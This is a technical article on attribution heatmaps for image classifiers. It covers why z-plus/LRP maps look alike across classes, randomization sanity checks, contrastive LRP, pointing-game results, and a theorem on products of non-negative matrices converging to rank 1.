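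The first step, randomizing the last layer, is closely related to changing the class. Under z-plus, the class enters the calculation only through one column of the last layer's matrix. Randomization replaces that column with one derived from random weights, so the new map in effect explains an invented class. Later steps go further by altering matrices that all the real classes share.

Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the z-plus maps, because an invented class can have a negative logit as easily as a positive one. Sixt and colleagues therefore also computed the SSIM with the map inverted and kept the higher value, so that a flipped sign alone would not count as a changed pattern. The maps from alpha1-beta0 and Deep Taylor Decomposition still remained very similar to the originals, even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. Their conference slides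 list the z-plus methods, PatternAttribution and Guided Backprop as insensitive to deeper layers, and LRP-z, the gradient and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input) as sensitive. Sixt and colleagues attribute the z-plus result to the chain of non-negative matrices, whose product approaches a rank-1 matrix.

The upper layers can still affect a z-plus map. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) deleted weights in VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. In a fully connected layer, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs, or about ten neurons if the layer has 4,096. In the convolutional layers, they kept only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps lost much of their content, far more than they had with random weights.

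A z-plus map can thus change a lot when relevance has only a few routes left. Switching classes resembles randomization more than deletion, because each class has its own weights but normally draws on many neurons. The deletion experiment therefore doesn't contradict the similarity between classes.

### The criticism of randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by randomization tests. Most of them had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the matter, but their arguments can be checked independently. They start from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Under randomization, Guided Backprop and LRP did worse than gradient-based methods because their maps changed less. In the other test, Binder and colleagues used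 blurred patches to cover the regions that each map rated highest, and recorded how far the network's score fell. By this measure, Guided Backprop and several variants of LRP were clearly better at finding the pixels on which the network relied than the gradient, gradient times input and a smoothed relative called Integrated Gradients.

Binder and colleagues argue that noise is part of the reason gradient-based methods can score well on the randomization test. If two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance in any window is zero on average, and the second factor of the SSIM shrinks to $k_2/(k_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2)$, which is close to 0. They prove that, if the means are fixed and the covariance is not negative, zero covariance minimizes the expected size of the SSIM. Random heatmaps generated without using the network would therefore do as well as possible on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU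 networks statistically resemble noise, and gradient times input inherits this property, so both methods can get good scores for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

The rest of the explanation is that some of the network's behavior survives randomization. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of water, random weights above them cannot make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the water dark before and after randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. If one of two equal-sized groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder's theorem implies that the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution under random weights. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and computed LRP maps with a composite of rules other than z-plus. The maps still highlighted the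 outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick, but not a lake or the grass. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals around a randomized layer, so even the logits partly survive.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong activations. In VGG-16, they started backward passes from only the strongest 10% of a layer's active neurons, then from only the weakest 10%, and measured how well each map aligned with the input image. Alignment differed noticeably between the two when the passes started in low layers, but the difference disappeared when they started in high layers. If they are right, a map can survive randomization whether or not the most active neurons keep their influence.

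Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should change when the weights change. They recommend using the similarity score only to test whether randomizing them has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

The criticism concerns randomized weights, but its point about noise applies equally to the random-logit test, which also relies on SSIM. Two noisy maps for different classes can have a low SSIM even if neither is informative about its class. Scores between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore do not prove that a method explains classes well, and differences within that range are not a sound basis for ranking methods. This objection does not apply to the z-plus result, because noise lowers SSIM and the z-plus methods scored close to 1.

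Some similarity between the heatmaps of two classes is correct, because changing only the class leaves all the network's activations the same. A lake that the lower layers ignore, for example, should be dark for every class. But this explains shared dark regions better than identical bright ones. Gu and colleagues also showed, by covering parts of a photograph, that neurons with almost identical z-plus maps depended on different pixels, so those maps agreed far more than the network's behaviour justified.

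Tests that cover parts of the image can also give good results for heatmaps that barely differ between classes. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a map that highlights this subject for every class will do well if the experimenter only tracks the score of the subject's class.

### Is LRP-z class-specific?

Kohlbrenner and colleagues looked at LRP-z maps for a cat and a dog and judged them hardly better at distinguishing the classes than alpha1-beta0 maps. The random-logit test, by contrast, puts LRP-z with the methods that respond to the class. Noise can reconcile these two findings. Take two signed maps of four pixels:

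| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dog | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Both maps mark all four pixels equally strongly, so a viewer looking for where the relevance lies sees the same area in both. But their covariance is zero, so the second factor of the SSIM, and therefore the score, is close to 0. Real LRP-z maps of deep networks are similarly speckled. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, where the gradient becomes more like noise as networks get deeper. The maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" can cover the same parts of the picture and still differ at individual pixels.

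If we take absolute values, the two maps in the example become identical. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the sign. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM from its weight-randomization test because of Binder's criticism. It correlates absolute values instead, on the grounds that signs may differ between the original and the randomized network. Binder and colleagues prefer signed values, noting that Integrated Gradients failed the randomization test on absolute values but passed it on signed ones. The choice hardly matters for z-plus, since all the pixels in a map share one sign and taking absolute values only undoes a sign flip of the whole map, but it could change the result for LRP-z.

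The speckles in an LRP-z map carry information about the class because they come from the gradient of the logit, which differs between "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". Sixt and colleagues are therefore right that the map depends on the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues are also right that a person can't use the map to tell which animal supports which class. SSIM can't detect this problem because it compares the maps only with each other, not with the positions of the cat and the dog.

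## Tests on images with several objects, and subtracting one class's heatmap from another's

On a photograph with several labelled objects, we can check whether the heatmap for "dog" is brightest on the dog. Zhang and colleagues devised such a test, called the pointing game, and used it to compare their plain heatmaps with contrastive ones, which subtract an opposing map from the chosen class's map. The contrastive maps are brightest on the right object more often, although both kinds use the same backward rule.

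### What a subtraction can reveal

Let $M$ stand for the whole chain of z-plus matrices from the output to the pixels. The maps for classes $a$ and $b$ are then $M v_a$ and $M v_b$, and

$$M v_a - M v_b = M (v_a - v_b)$$

Subtracting two finished maps thus gives the same result as subtracting their starting vectors and propagating the difference once. Zhang and colleagues use this property to make a contrastive map in a single backward pass. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, prove more generally that under any linear backward rule, the result is the same whichever layer you subtract at.

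The subtraction adds no information, since $M$ is the same as before. It only removes what the two maps share. If both classes start with one unit of relevance, each map sums to 1 because z-plus conserves relevance, and their difference sums to 0. If $M$ turned every starting vector into the same pattern, the two maps would be identical and their difference would be zero at every pixel. So if a contrastive map reliably finds the right object, the plain maps must differ, even if they look alike.

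This reasoning requires both classes to start with the same amount of relevance. If one started with 20 units and the other with 10, subtracting two identical patterns would leave the same pattern at half the strength of the first, which could be mistaken for an ordinary heatmap. The three main constructions avoid this by balancing the positive and negative sides.

### Choosing what to subtract

The contrastive map of Excitation Backprop, c-MWP, compares a class with its opposite. For "elephant", Zhang and colleagues imagine a "non-elephant" neuron with the same incoming weights but reversed signs. The z-plus rule follows only positive weights, so from this neuron it reaches the hidden neurons whose weights to "elephant" are negative. Each of the two neurons distributes a probability of 1 over the hidden layer. The method subtracts the "non-elephant" distribution from the "elephant" one,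 propagates the difference down through the remaining layers, and sets any negative values in the resulting map to zero.

For an output neuron with contributions of 6, 3 and −3, the "elephant" side gives shares of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the "non-elephant" side gives 0, 0 and 1. The difference is 2/3, 1/3 and −1. The alpha-beta formula gives the same result with α = β = 1, a setting that LRP excludes because it doesn't conserve relevance. In effect, c-MWP includes negative weights in one layer and applies z-plus in all the others.

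The subtraction works well only if the two sides are comparable. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the normalization, which divides each neuron's shares so that they add up to 1. GoogLeNet's accuracy in the pointing game on a difficult set of photographs fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. Normalizing only the two finished maps before subtracting them raised accuracy to 58.1%, still below the plain map's 60.4%.

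Gu and colleagues extended the idea to pixel heatmaps under the name contrastive LRP, which has two versions. The first reverses the signs of the output neuron's weights, as c-MWP does, but starts from the logit. The second leaves the weights unchanged and starts with $z_t$ on the target class and $-z_t/(N-1)$ on every other class, where $z_t$ is the target logit and $N$ is the number of classes. Both versions set negative pixels to zero at the end. In Sixt and colleagues' description of the second version, the other classes start from their own logits, and each map is then divided by its sum. The two descriptions agree only if the other logits are all equal.

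Iwana and colleagues considered the equal penalties arbitrary. Their softmax-gradient LRP starts from the derivative of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to each logit:

$$R_t = p_t (1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\, p_n \quad \text{for every other class } n$$

The values add up to zero here too, but a class with a high probability now gets a larger penalty. The following table applies the formulas to an invented four-class classifier, on a photograph where "zebra" has a logit of 12.

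| | Zebra | Elephant | Banjo | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Start of plain LRP | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of contrastive LRP, all-classes version | 12 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Start of softmax-gradient LRP | 0.24 | −0.18 | −0.036 | −0.024 |

"Elephant" receives a third of the penalty in contrastive LRP and three-quarters of it in softmax-gradient LRP. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its share in contrastive LRP would be only 1/999. Yet when Gu and colleagues applied contrastive LRP to photographs of zebras and elephants, only the zebras remained in the "zebra" map. The subtracted map is an average over 999 classes, nearly all unrelated to elephants, and it can cancel the elephant only if it is at least as bright over the elephant as the plain "zebra" map. This result is therefore further evidence that z-plus maps for unrelated classes highlight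 the same objects.

Iwana and colleagues give a small example where uniform penalties from two other classes cancel a hidden neuron that strongly supports the target, which puts the relevance on the wrong input. They also report that contrastive LRP does worse when the data contain many classes similar to the target, as with ImageNet's birds. Their own method did badly when the target filled the picture. It also did badly when the target was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, because the penalties from the other objects overwhelmed it. Contrastive LRP had the same problem with minor objects.

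Wang and Wang also weight the other classes by a softmax over their logits, which gives the same proportions as Iwana's penalties. Their argument for contrasting classes does not depend on any fault in z-plus. If a linear classifier's weights from one pixel increase by the same amount for every class, all the logits shift equally and the probabilities stay the same. But the pixel's contribution to the zebra logit changes, so an explanation of that logit changes even though the decision does not. A contrast between classes cancels the shared change.

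Other authors subtract an average over classes. According to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the contrastive method that Tsunakawa and colleagues designed for object detectors subtracts the average relevance of all other classes from the relevance for one class. In *EVO-LRP* (2025), Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues use an evolutionary search to tune the alpha-beta rule separately for each layer of VGG-16, then subtract an all-class map. They describe the subtraction in words, once as removing the all-class map and once as removing the average. If the all-class map is a sum over 1,000 classes, it could be much larger than the map for one class. Subtracting an average may instead remove too little if each class starts from its own logit, since negative logits would offset positive ones.

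*EVO-LRP* shows two photographs with two classes each. In one, the map for "wine bottle" is positive on the bottle and negative on the bread, while the map for "French loaf" highlights the loaf. In the other, the map for "bookshop" highlights shelves and books, although the network gave that class a score of only 0.008, and the map for "stole" highlights the garment. *EVO-LRP* attributes this separation to the tuning. But subtraction also separates classes under untuned z-plus, so the pictures do not show what the tuning contributed. A fair test would apply the same subtraction to untuned maps of the same photographs. The numerical results measure faithfulness, sparseness and stability, but not whether the map for a class falls on the right object.

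### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues used the PASCAL VOC07 test set (4,952 images) and the COCO validation set (40,137 images, 80 categories), whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. For each collection, they retrained only the output layer of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They made a heatmap for every category present in an image and found its brightest point. A point on an object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one, counted as a hit. They calculated the percentage of hits for each category and averaged over the categories.

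The researchers supplied the correct category, so the game does not penalize a network for failing to recognize an object. It also ignores everything in the map except the maximum. Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the target category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. These are the percentages for VGG-16, with a baseline that always points at the centre:

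| | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| MWP (plain z-plus) | 76.9 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| c-MWP (contrastive) | 80.0 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 44.2 |

The contrastive map gains only 3.1 points over the plain one on all of VOC07, but 11.7 on the difficult images. We would expect this if plain maps highlight objects in general, since this does little harm unless the image contains a second object, where the map's maximum may then fall. GoogLeNet and a smaller network, CNN-S, gave similar results, with gains between 8.8 and 11.9 points on the difficult subsets. On COCO, GoogLeNet's contrastive maps were the best of the methods tested for 69 of the 80 categories, and did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls.

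The plain map still beats the centre baseline by about 13 points on the difficult subsets, but it could do so without responding to the category. A map that always marked the most prominent object would also beat the baseline whenever that object was the target. The percentages do not measure how often the brightest point moved when the category changed.

Two details of the set-up may also have helped the plain map. The VGG-16 maps stop at the fourth pooling layer, pool4, so the relevance passes through only three fully connected and three convolutional layers. To reach the pixels, it would have to pass through ten more convolutional layers, where it could lose more of what distinguishes the classes. The result therefore doesn't show how well a plain pixel heatmap would do. Zhang and colleagues also ran LRP with its inventors' software, but not on VGG-16, where one map took 30 seconds.

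Zhang and colleagues also applied the networks to whole photographs, which are often oblong, so the output for each category was a small grid of scores, and the backward pass started from this grid. If "dog" scored higher at the left end and "chair" at the right, the plain maps for the two categories would start from different places and could differ for that reason alone.

The choice of layer mattered less for the contrastive maps. On the difficult VOC07 images, GoogLeNet's accuracy changed little between the low pooling layer pool1 and the much higher pool3, and fell slightly at the last layer before the output, where the map is only seven cells across. The class-specific difference therefore remained after z-plus propagation through most of GoogLeNet. Subtraction also raised the accuracy of the deconvolution method, which also discards negative signals during the backward pass, from 49.4%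 to 67.7%.

A map can miss in the pointing game even when it correctly shows what the network relies on. Zhang and colleagues found that the map for "sink" could point to the tap, because taps and sinks usually appear together in photographs. This counts as a miss even if the network uses the tap to recognise sinks.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*. They extended Excitation Backprop to a recurrent network, which processes the frames of a video in sequence, and tested whether the maps pointed to the person performing an action. The plain version scored 61.5% and the contrastive version 39.1%. For surfing, the plain map marked the surfer and the contrastive map marked the waves; for a basketball dunk, the contrastive map marked the hoop. Waves and hoops distinguish these actions from others better than a human figure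 does, but the annotators had drawn their boxes around people.

The plain maps were better at finding the only actor in a scene, but the contrastive maps did better when Bargal and colleagues joined two videos of different actions and used the maps to find one of them. The target action filled 65 frames of a 128-frame clip, and its length was known in advance. The contrastive maps reached an average precision of 73.5%, against 56.3% for the plain ones.

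### Why pictures of one object hide the effect

The same reversal occurs with still images. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GoogLeNet's maps to locate the dominant object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them, and counted an error if the overlap with the true box was less than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The plain map had an error rate of 38.7%, the lowest of the seven methods compared, while the contrastive map had 57.0%.

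Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The box has to cover the whole object, but a contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part, such as an animal's face. The plain map would have a low error rate on such images even if it highlighted the dominant object for every class, because the test only uses the map for that object's class.

Zhang and colleagues' test shows the change within a single collection of captioned photographs. It involved matching a phrase from a caption, such as "a woman" or "sunglasses", to a region of the picture, with five guesses allowed. For people, who are often the main subject, the plain map gave the right region 68.6% of the time and the contrastive map 63.5%. The contrastive map did better for clothing (47.6% against 37.7%) and body parts (24.5% against 16.1%). Clothes and body parts are attached to people, so a map that marks the whole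 person does not locate them well.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers took so long to notice the problem partly because standard collections, including ImageNet, show a single class of object per image. ImageNet does include some scenes with several objects, and Iwana and colleagues found a spider on its web, people near a submarine, and guitars beside a banjo. But each photograph has only one label, and an evaluation that uses only this label produces no heatmap for the other objects, such as the spider.

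Gu and colleagues ran a harder version of the pointing game on the ImageNet validation set, where pointing at the centre is surprisingly accurate. For each map, they kept the brightest pixels until these accounted for a chosen percentage of the total relevance, and counted a hit only if these pixels lay inside the target's box. Both versions of contrastive LRP did much better than plain LRP on AlexNet and VGG-16 at every percentage. Gu and colleagues conclude that subtraction removes relevance from cluttered backgrounds and from other objects. However, most of the pictures contain only one object, so the background could account for nearly all of the improvement.

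Iwana and colleagues adapted the same game and reported that softmax-gradient LRP was the most accurate of the LRP methods. Their written definition counts each bright pixel separately as a hit or a miss, so the hit rate for random points should be about equal to the box's share of the image area. But their random baseline was near zero, which fits Gu's all-or-nothing scoring better, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret.

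### Covering the brightest patch

Patch tests don't need anyone to draw a box. For the correct class of each ImageNet validation image, Gu and colleagues covered the patch around the map's brightest point, as in their experiment on eight hidden neurons, and measured how far the activation of the class's output neuron fell. These are the average drops:

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
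| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Plain LRP (z-plus) | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

On AlexNet, contrastive LRP improves on plain LRP by 25% to 29%. On VGG-16, the improvement is only 4% to 5%, and Guided Backprop beats both versions with a drop 21% larger than plain LRP's. Gu and colleagues present the test as a measure of how well a map discriminates between classes, but it must be measuring something else if Guided Backprop wins. Their own introduction describes Guided Backprop as non-discriminative, and Sixt and colleagues found that its maps stayed the same when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16.

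A map can score well on this test by marking a patch that matters to the correct class, even if it marks the same patch for every class. Testing for class-sensitivity would also require recording the other classes' activations and checking that covering the "dog" patch lowers the "dog" activation more than the "chair" activation. Gu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for eight hidden neurons, but not for the output classes.

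Iwana and colleagues covered the brightest patch of the heatmap for the correct class and measured how much that class's probability fell. Softmax-gradient LRP did best among the LRP methods at every patch size, from 1 to 9 pixels across. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, did slightly better still for patches of 5 pixels or more. Because a method might do well on this test just by finding the most prominent object, they repeated it for the class with the second-highest probability.

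This time softmax-gradient LRP was best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM dropped below contrastive LRP. Covering the patch that plain LRP marked as most relevant to the second class made that class more probable on average, as did covering a random patch. Iwana and colleagues infer that the marked patch lay on the object of the most probable class, so covering it made the second class more probable.

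That explanation fits the zebra and elephant pictures, but the softmax allows another one. Suppose that only two classes matter, both dog breeds, with logits of 10 and 9, and that covering the dog's head reduces them to 9 and 8.5. The second breed's logit fell, so a heatmap of that logit was right to highlight the head. But the second breed's probability rises from 27% to 38%, because the first breed's logit fell more. ImageNet has many similar classes, so the network's second guess is often closely related to its first, and some of the increase under plain LRP could come from cases like this.

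The test also favors softmax-gradient LRP, which starts from the derivative of the quantity that Iwana and colleagues measured. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) raises a similar problem with Wang and Wang's evaluation, which measured only changes in the class probability. On this measure, the review says, a map propagated from the probability would obviously beat one propagated from the logit. Iwana and colleagues' ranking of the contrastive methods is therefore weaker evidence than their poor result for plain LRP, which, like a random patch, failed to lower the target's probability.

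### Whether subtraction leaves the cause in place

Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive maps are more sensitive to the class, but object that the chain of z-plus matrices still approaches a rank-1 matrix, which is the underlying problem. They think contrastive LRP shows much the same thing as the faint difference between their own "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" maps. They predict that c-MWP maps would become class-insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

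The linearity of z-plus supports the first part of the objection. Subtraction leaves $M$ unchanged and can only reveal a difference that remains after $M$ is applied. It doesn't help someone who looks at an unsubtracted map, and it would fail if the difference shrank to the size of rounding errors. If Sixt's figure is a mean, the difference between the cat and spaniel maps is thousands of times larger than rounding errors, so subtracting one map from the other should still yield a meaningful map.

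The pointing game provides more direct evidence that what remains after subtraction is informative. If it were numerical noise, subtracting the maps could not have raised accuracy by about 12 points on the difficult images. This evidence extends down to pool4 in VGG-16 and pool1 in GoogLeNet. There is less evidence for pixel maps, mainly Gu's and Iwana's pictures and the test on eight hidden neurons.

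A small difference between maps may reflect how the network works. Rieger, Chormai and colleagues, in *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, propose that all classes share one prominent internal representation, and that the network distinguishes them by small differences within it. On a picture of flared trousers, for example, "trousers" and "dress" would share most of the garment and differ over the gap between the legs. An explanation method that departs too far from the network's function could then show the shared part for every class. If this hypothesis holds, the faint difference between the maps is the part that matters for the decision.

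Nobody has directly tested the prediction about extra fully connected layers. The recurrent network used by Bargal and colleagues offers a partial comparison, since relevance for an early frame passes back through many time steps, each much like another dense layer. Their contrastive maps still showed which part of a joined video contained the target action. But every frame also feeds into the network at its own time step, so the relevance has more routes than in a plain stack of layers.

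Unlike plain maps, contrastive maps have positive and negative parts that balance, so some pixels are always positive unless the two maps being subtracted are identical. Rescaling then makes the strongest of these pixels fully bright. A contrastive map for "submarine" would therefore highlight part of a zebra photograph, and the brightness would not be evidence that the network had detected a submarine. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their contrastive maps did not always make sense for the class. They also found that the maps for similar classes remained similar, and left finer distinctions to later work.

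## Why the heatmaps come out alike

The z-plus backward pass applies the same matrices for every class, so those matrices must remove most of the difference between two classes' starting vectors. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of active and inactive neurons, Sixt and colleagues to repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices, and Zheng and colleagues to a tendency of such rules to reproduce the input image.

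### Masks and pooling switches

The ReLU masks record which ReLUs are active in the forward pass, and the pooling switches record which input each max-pooling window selects. Both depend on the image and the weights, but not on the class the user later chooses to explain.

Gu and colleagues trace how relevance moves down through the network. Only active neurons can receive relevance in a fully connected layer, and only the largest input in each window can receive it in a max-pooling layer. Relevance therefore reaches only certain neurons in the convolutional layers, and below them only the pixels in those neurons' patches. Gu and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps show the same pattern because the same neurons receive relevance for every class. They also ruled out approximation error as the cause. The Deep Taylor derivation of z-plus keeps only first-order terms, but they proved that the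 higher-order terms lead to the same rules.

This argument shows at most that two heatmaps have the same non-zero pixels. One map could have values of 0.9 and 0.1 on two pixels where another has 0.1 and 0.9, and the two would look different. Gu and colleagues accept that the relevance values differ between classes. They rely on earlier findings that almost all of a network's information about an image lies in which neurons are active rather than in how active they are. But those findings are about activations, and relevance could behave differently.

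Under z-plus, the sets of neurons that receive relevance for two classes differ slightly in the last hidden layer. A neuron there with a positive weight to "zebra" and a negative one to "elephant" receives relevance only from "zebra". In the layers below, the sets are probably the same, because an active neuron receives relevance if it has a positive weight to at least one of the many neurons that already have it.

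Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation in one sentence of their related-work section. They write that "missing" masks and switches do not cause the effect, which misstates the claim, since Gu blamed the masks and switches that are present. They cite no experiment there, but their random-logit test provides a good counterexample to Gu's explanation. LRP-z, or gradient times input, uses the same masks and switches, yet its maps changed with the class.

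*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares heatmaps for VGG-16's highest logit and several randomly chosen ones, all on the same photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient maps changed greatly from one logit to another, while the Guided Backprop maps hardly changed. Both methods use the same ReLU masks and pooling switches from the forward pass. Guided Backprop differs only in blocking negative signals on the backward pass, so this step must make its maps insensitive to the class. DeconvNet, which also blocks negative signals but ignores the ReLU masks, produced maps that hardly changed either.

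The gradient's values change with the class while the masks stay fixed, so the masks cannot determine those values, whether or not the gradient is noisy. The mask explanation therefore fails despite the warning by Binder and colleagues that noise lowers similarity scores.

Gu and colleagues would dispute the premise, because they describe plain gradient maps as non-discriminative too and offer their account as the reason. Nie and colleagues describe these maps in the opposite way, yet both groups cite 2016 work by Mahendran and Vedaldi for their descriptions. They may disagree about what counts as a difference, as with the speckled LRP-z maps of a cat and a dog. The masks could well explain the shared outline, and they do explain the shared dark areas, because a pixel that feeds no active neuron gets no relevance for any class. They don't explain why z-plus gives two classes almost the same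 values inside the outline.

### A product of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues start from the fact that none of the z-plus matrices has a negative entry. Suppose that the product $C$ of the whole chain has rank 1, meaning that it equals $c\,\gamma^T$ for some pair of fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Then, for the starting vector $v_k$ of class $k$,

$$C v_k = c\,(\gamma^T v_k)$$

The bracket is a single number, so every class gets the same pattern $c$ multiplied by its own number. Rescaling for display removes that number's magnitude but keeps its sign.

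Their theorem gives conditions under which a product approaches this form. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit. (If the sizes vary, the matrices of each size must approach a limit of their own.) The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or with two columns at right angles to each other. In all other cases,

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = \bar{c}\,\gamma^T$$

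Hajnal and Friedland had proved similar results for square matrices. The new version allows layers of different widths.

Each column of a z-plus matrix lists how one neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. The theorem excludes columns of zeros, which belong to neurons with no positive contributions, and pairs of columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two neurons receive positive contributions from entirely separate inputs. The theorem has to exclude this case because the identity matrix has columns at right angles, and repeatedly multiplying two different vectors by it never makes them more alike.

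The columns of the product are vectors with no negative coordinates, so they span a cone in the positive part of the space. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each vector with a sum of the old vectors, with non-negative weights, which stays inside the cone. Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the widest angle between any two vectors. This cosine never falls and cannot exceed 1, so it must approach a limit. Unless the limit matrix is of the excluded kind, a limit below 1 would require the cosine to grow by at least some fixed factor infinitely often, which is impossible. The cosine therefore approaches 1, and the cone shrinks to a single direction.

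The random walk that Zhang and colleagues used to define Excitation Backprop is another way to see this. Suppose one walk starts at "zebra" and another at "elephant". Each step depends only on the neuron the walk has reached, so once the two walks meet at a neuron, they have the same chances of ending at any given pixel. The heatmaps can therefore differ only because of walks that never meet. If every pair of neurons in a layer has at least 80% of its shares in common, at most 20% of the difference between the maps remains after that layer. If two columns are at right angles, they have nothing in common, and the whole difference can remain.

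### An example with two groups of neurons

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that each layer has two groups of neurons, and that all the neurons in a group divide their relevance between the two groups below in the same way. The groups are necessary because a single input cannot contribute both positively and negatively to the same neuron, whereas a group of inputs can do both. These matrices hold the groups' shares of the positive and the negative contributions:

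$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^- = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

One class starts with all its relevance in the first group, $(1, 0)$, and the other with all of it in the second, $(0, 1)$. The L1 distance between these vectors is 2. One z-plus layer turns them into $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, reducing the distance to 0.4. After three layers they are $(0.504, 0.496)$ and $(0.496, 0.504)$, which would look the same on an ordinary colour scale.

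The general alpha-beta rule uses $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$ in place of $Z^+$. The table gives the L1 difference under three settings.

| | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha1-beta0 (z-plus) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| alpha2-beta1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.024 | 0.8 |
| alpha5-beta4 | 2 | 5.2 | 13.52 | 35.152 | 2.6 |

Under alpha2-beta1, the combined matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. It has no negative entries at the level of groups, so the theorem applies and the difference still disappears, but more slowly. After 15 such layers it would be about 0.07, compared with less than a ten-billionth under z-plus. Under alpha5-beta4, the matrix has 1.8 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, and the difference grows. After three layers, the map for the first class is $(9.288, -8.288)$. Its entries still add up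 to 1, but they are large and nearly cancel, much like the unstable messages of LRP-z.

Negative terms help here because the two groups contribute differently to the positive and negative sides. If $Z^-$ equaled $Z^+$, every alpha-beta setting would shrink the difference by the same factor of 0.2. Whether a rule with negative terms preserves the class therefore depends on where in the network the opposing contributions come from.

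### From an infinite product to sixteen layers

The theorem concerns an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only sixteen layers with weights, and a product that converges to rank 1 in the limit can still be far from it after sixteen steps. Sixt and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, starting from the last layer, and measured the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product. They made the matrices non-negative either by replacing negative entries with zero, which left about half the entries at zero, or by taking absolute values. The similarity approached 1 exponentially in both cases, though slightly more slowly with the zeros. After seven multiplications, the columns had converged to a single vector up to floating-point precision.

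Fast convergence is expected for wide random matrices because each entry of a new column is a sum of hundreds or thousands of independent non-negative terms, so chance differences between columns average out. This argument applies less cleanly to trained networks, where the neurons' shares depend on learned weights and on the activations for one image, and are not independent of each other.

Cosine similarity is also insensitive to small differences between nearly parallel vectors. Two vectors that differ by 1% of their length can have a cosine of 0.99995. In single-precision arithmetic, the cosine rounds to 1 once they differ by less than about one part in 4,000, though a contrastive map could still use that difference.

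In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues could still improve their VGG-16 maps by subtraction after six layers with weights, which suggests that trained networks converge more slowly than the simulated ones. However, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random relevance vectors through trained networks and found that the vectors aligned strongly under z-plus. They call this measurement cosine similarity convergence (CSC).

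The simulation also leaves out position. A convolutional kernel in VGG-16 covers 3 by 3 cells, but Sixt and colleagues treated each kernel as 1 by 1, so a layer with 256 input and 128 output channels became a 256-by-128 matrix. A 1-by-1 convolution mixes the channels at one location and never moves relevance elsewhere. Columns for different locations are then at right angles, which is an excluded case. Convergence therefore happens separately at each location. If "zebra" puts 90% of its relevance on the left half of the picture and "elephant" puts 10% there, no number of 1-by-1 layers will change those percentages. The detail within each half will be the same for both classes, but its brightness will differ.

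Kernels of 3 by 3 cells overlap, so relevance can spread by one cell per layer. Neurons more than two cells apart still share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so convergence is still possible. After enough layers, the regions reached from two distant neurons overlap, and the product can approach rank 1, but more slowly than in a fully connected network.

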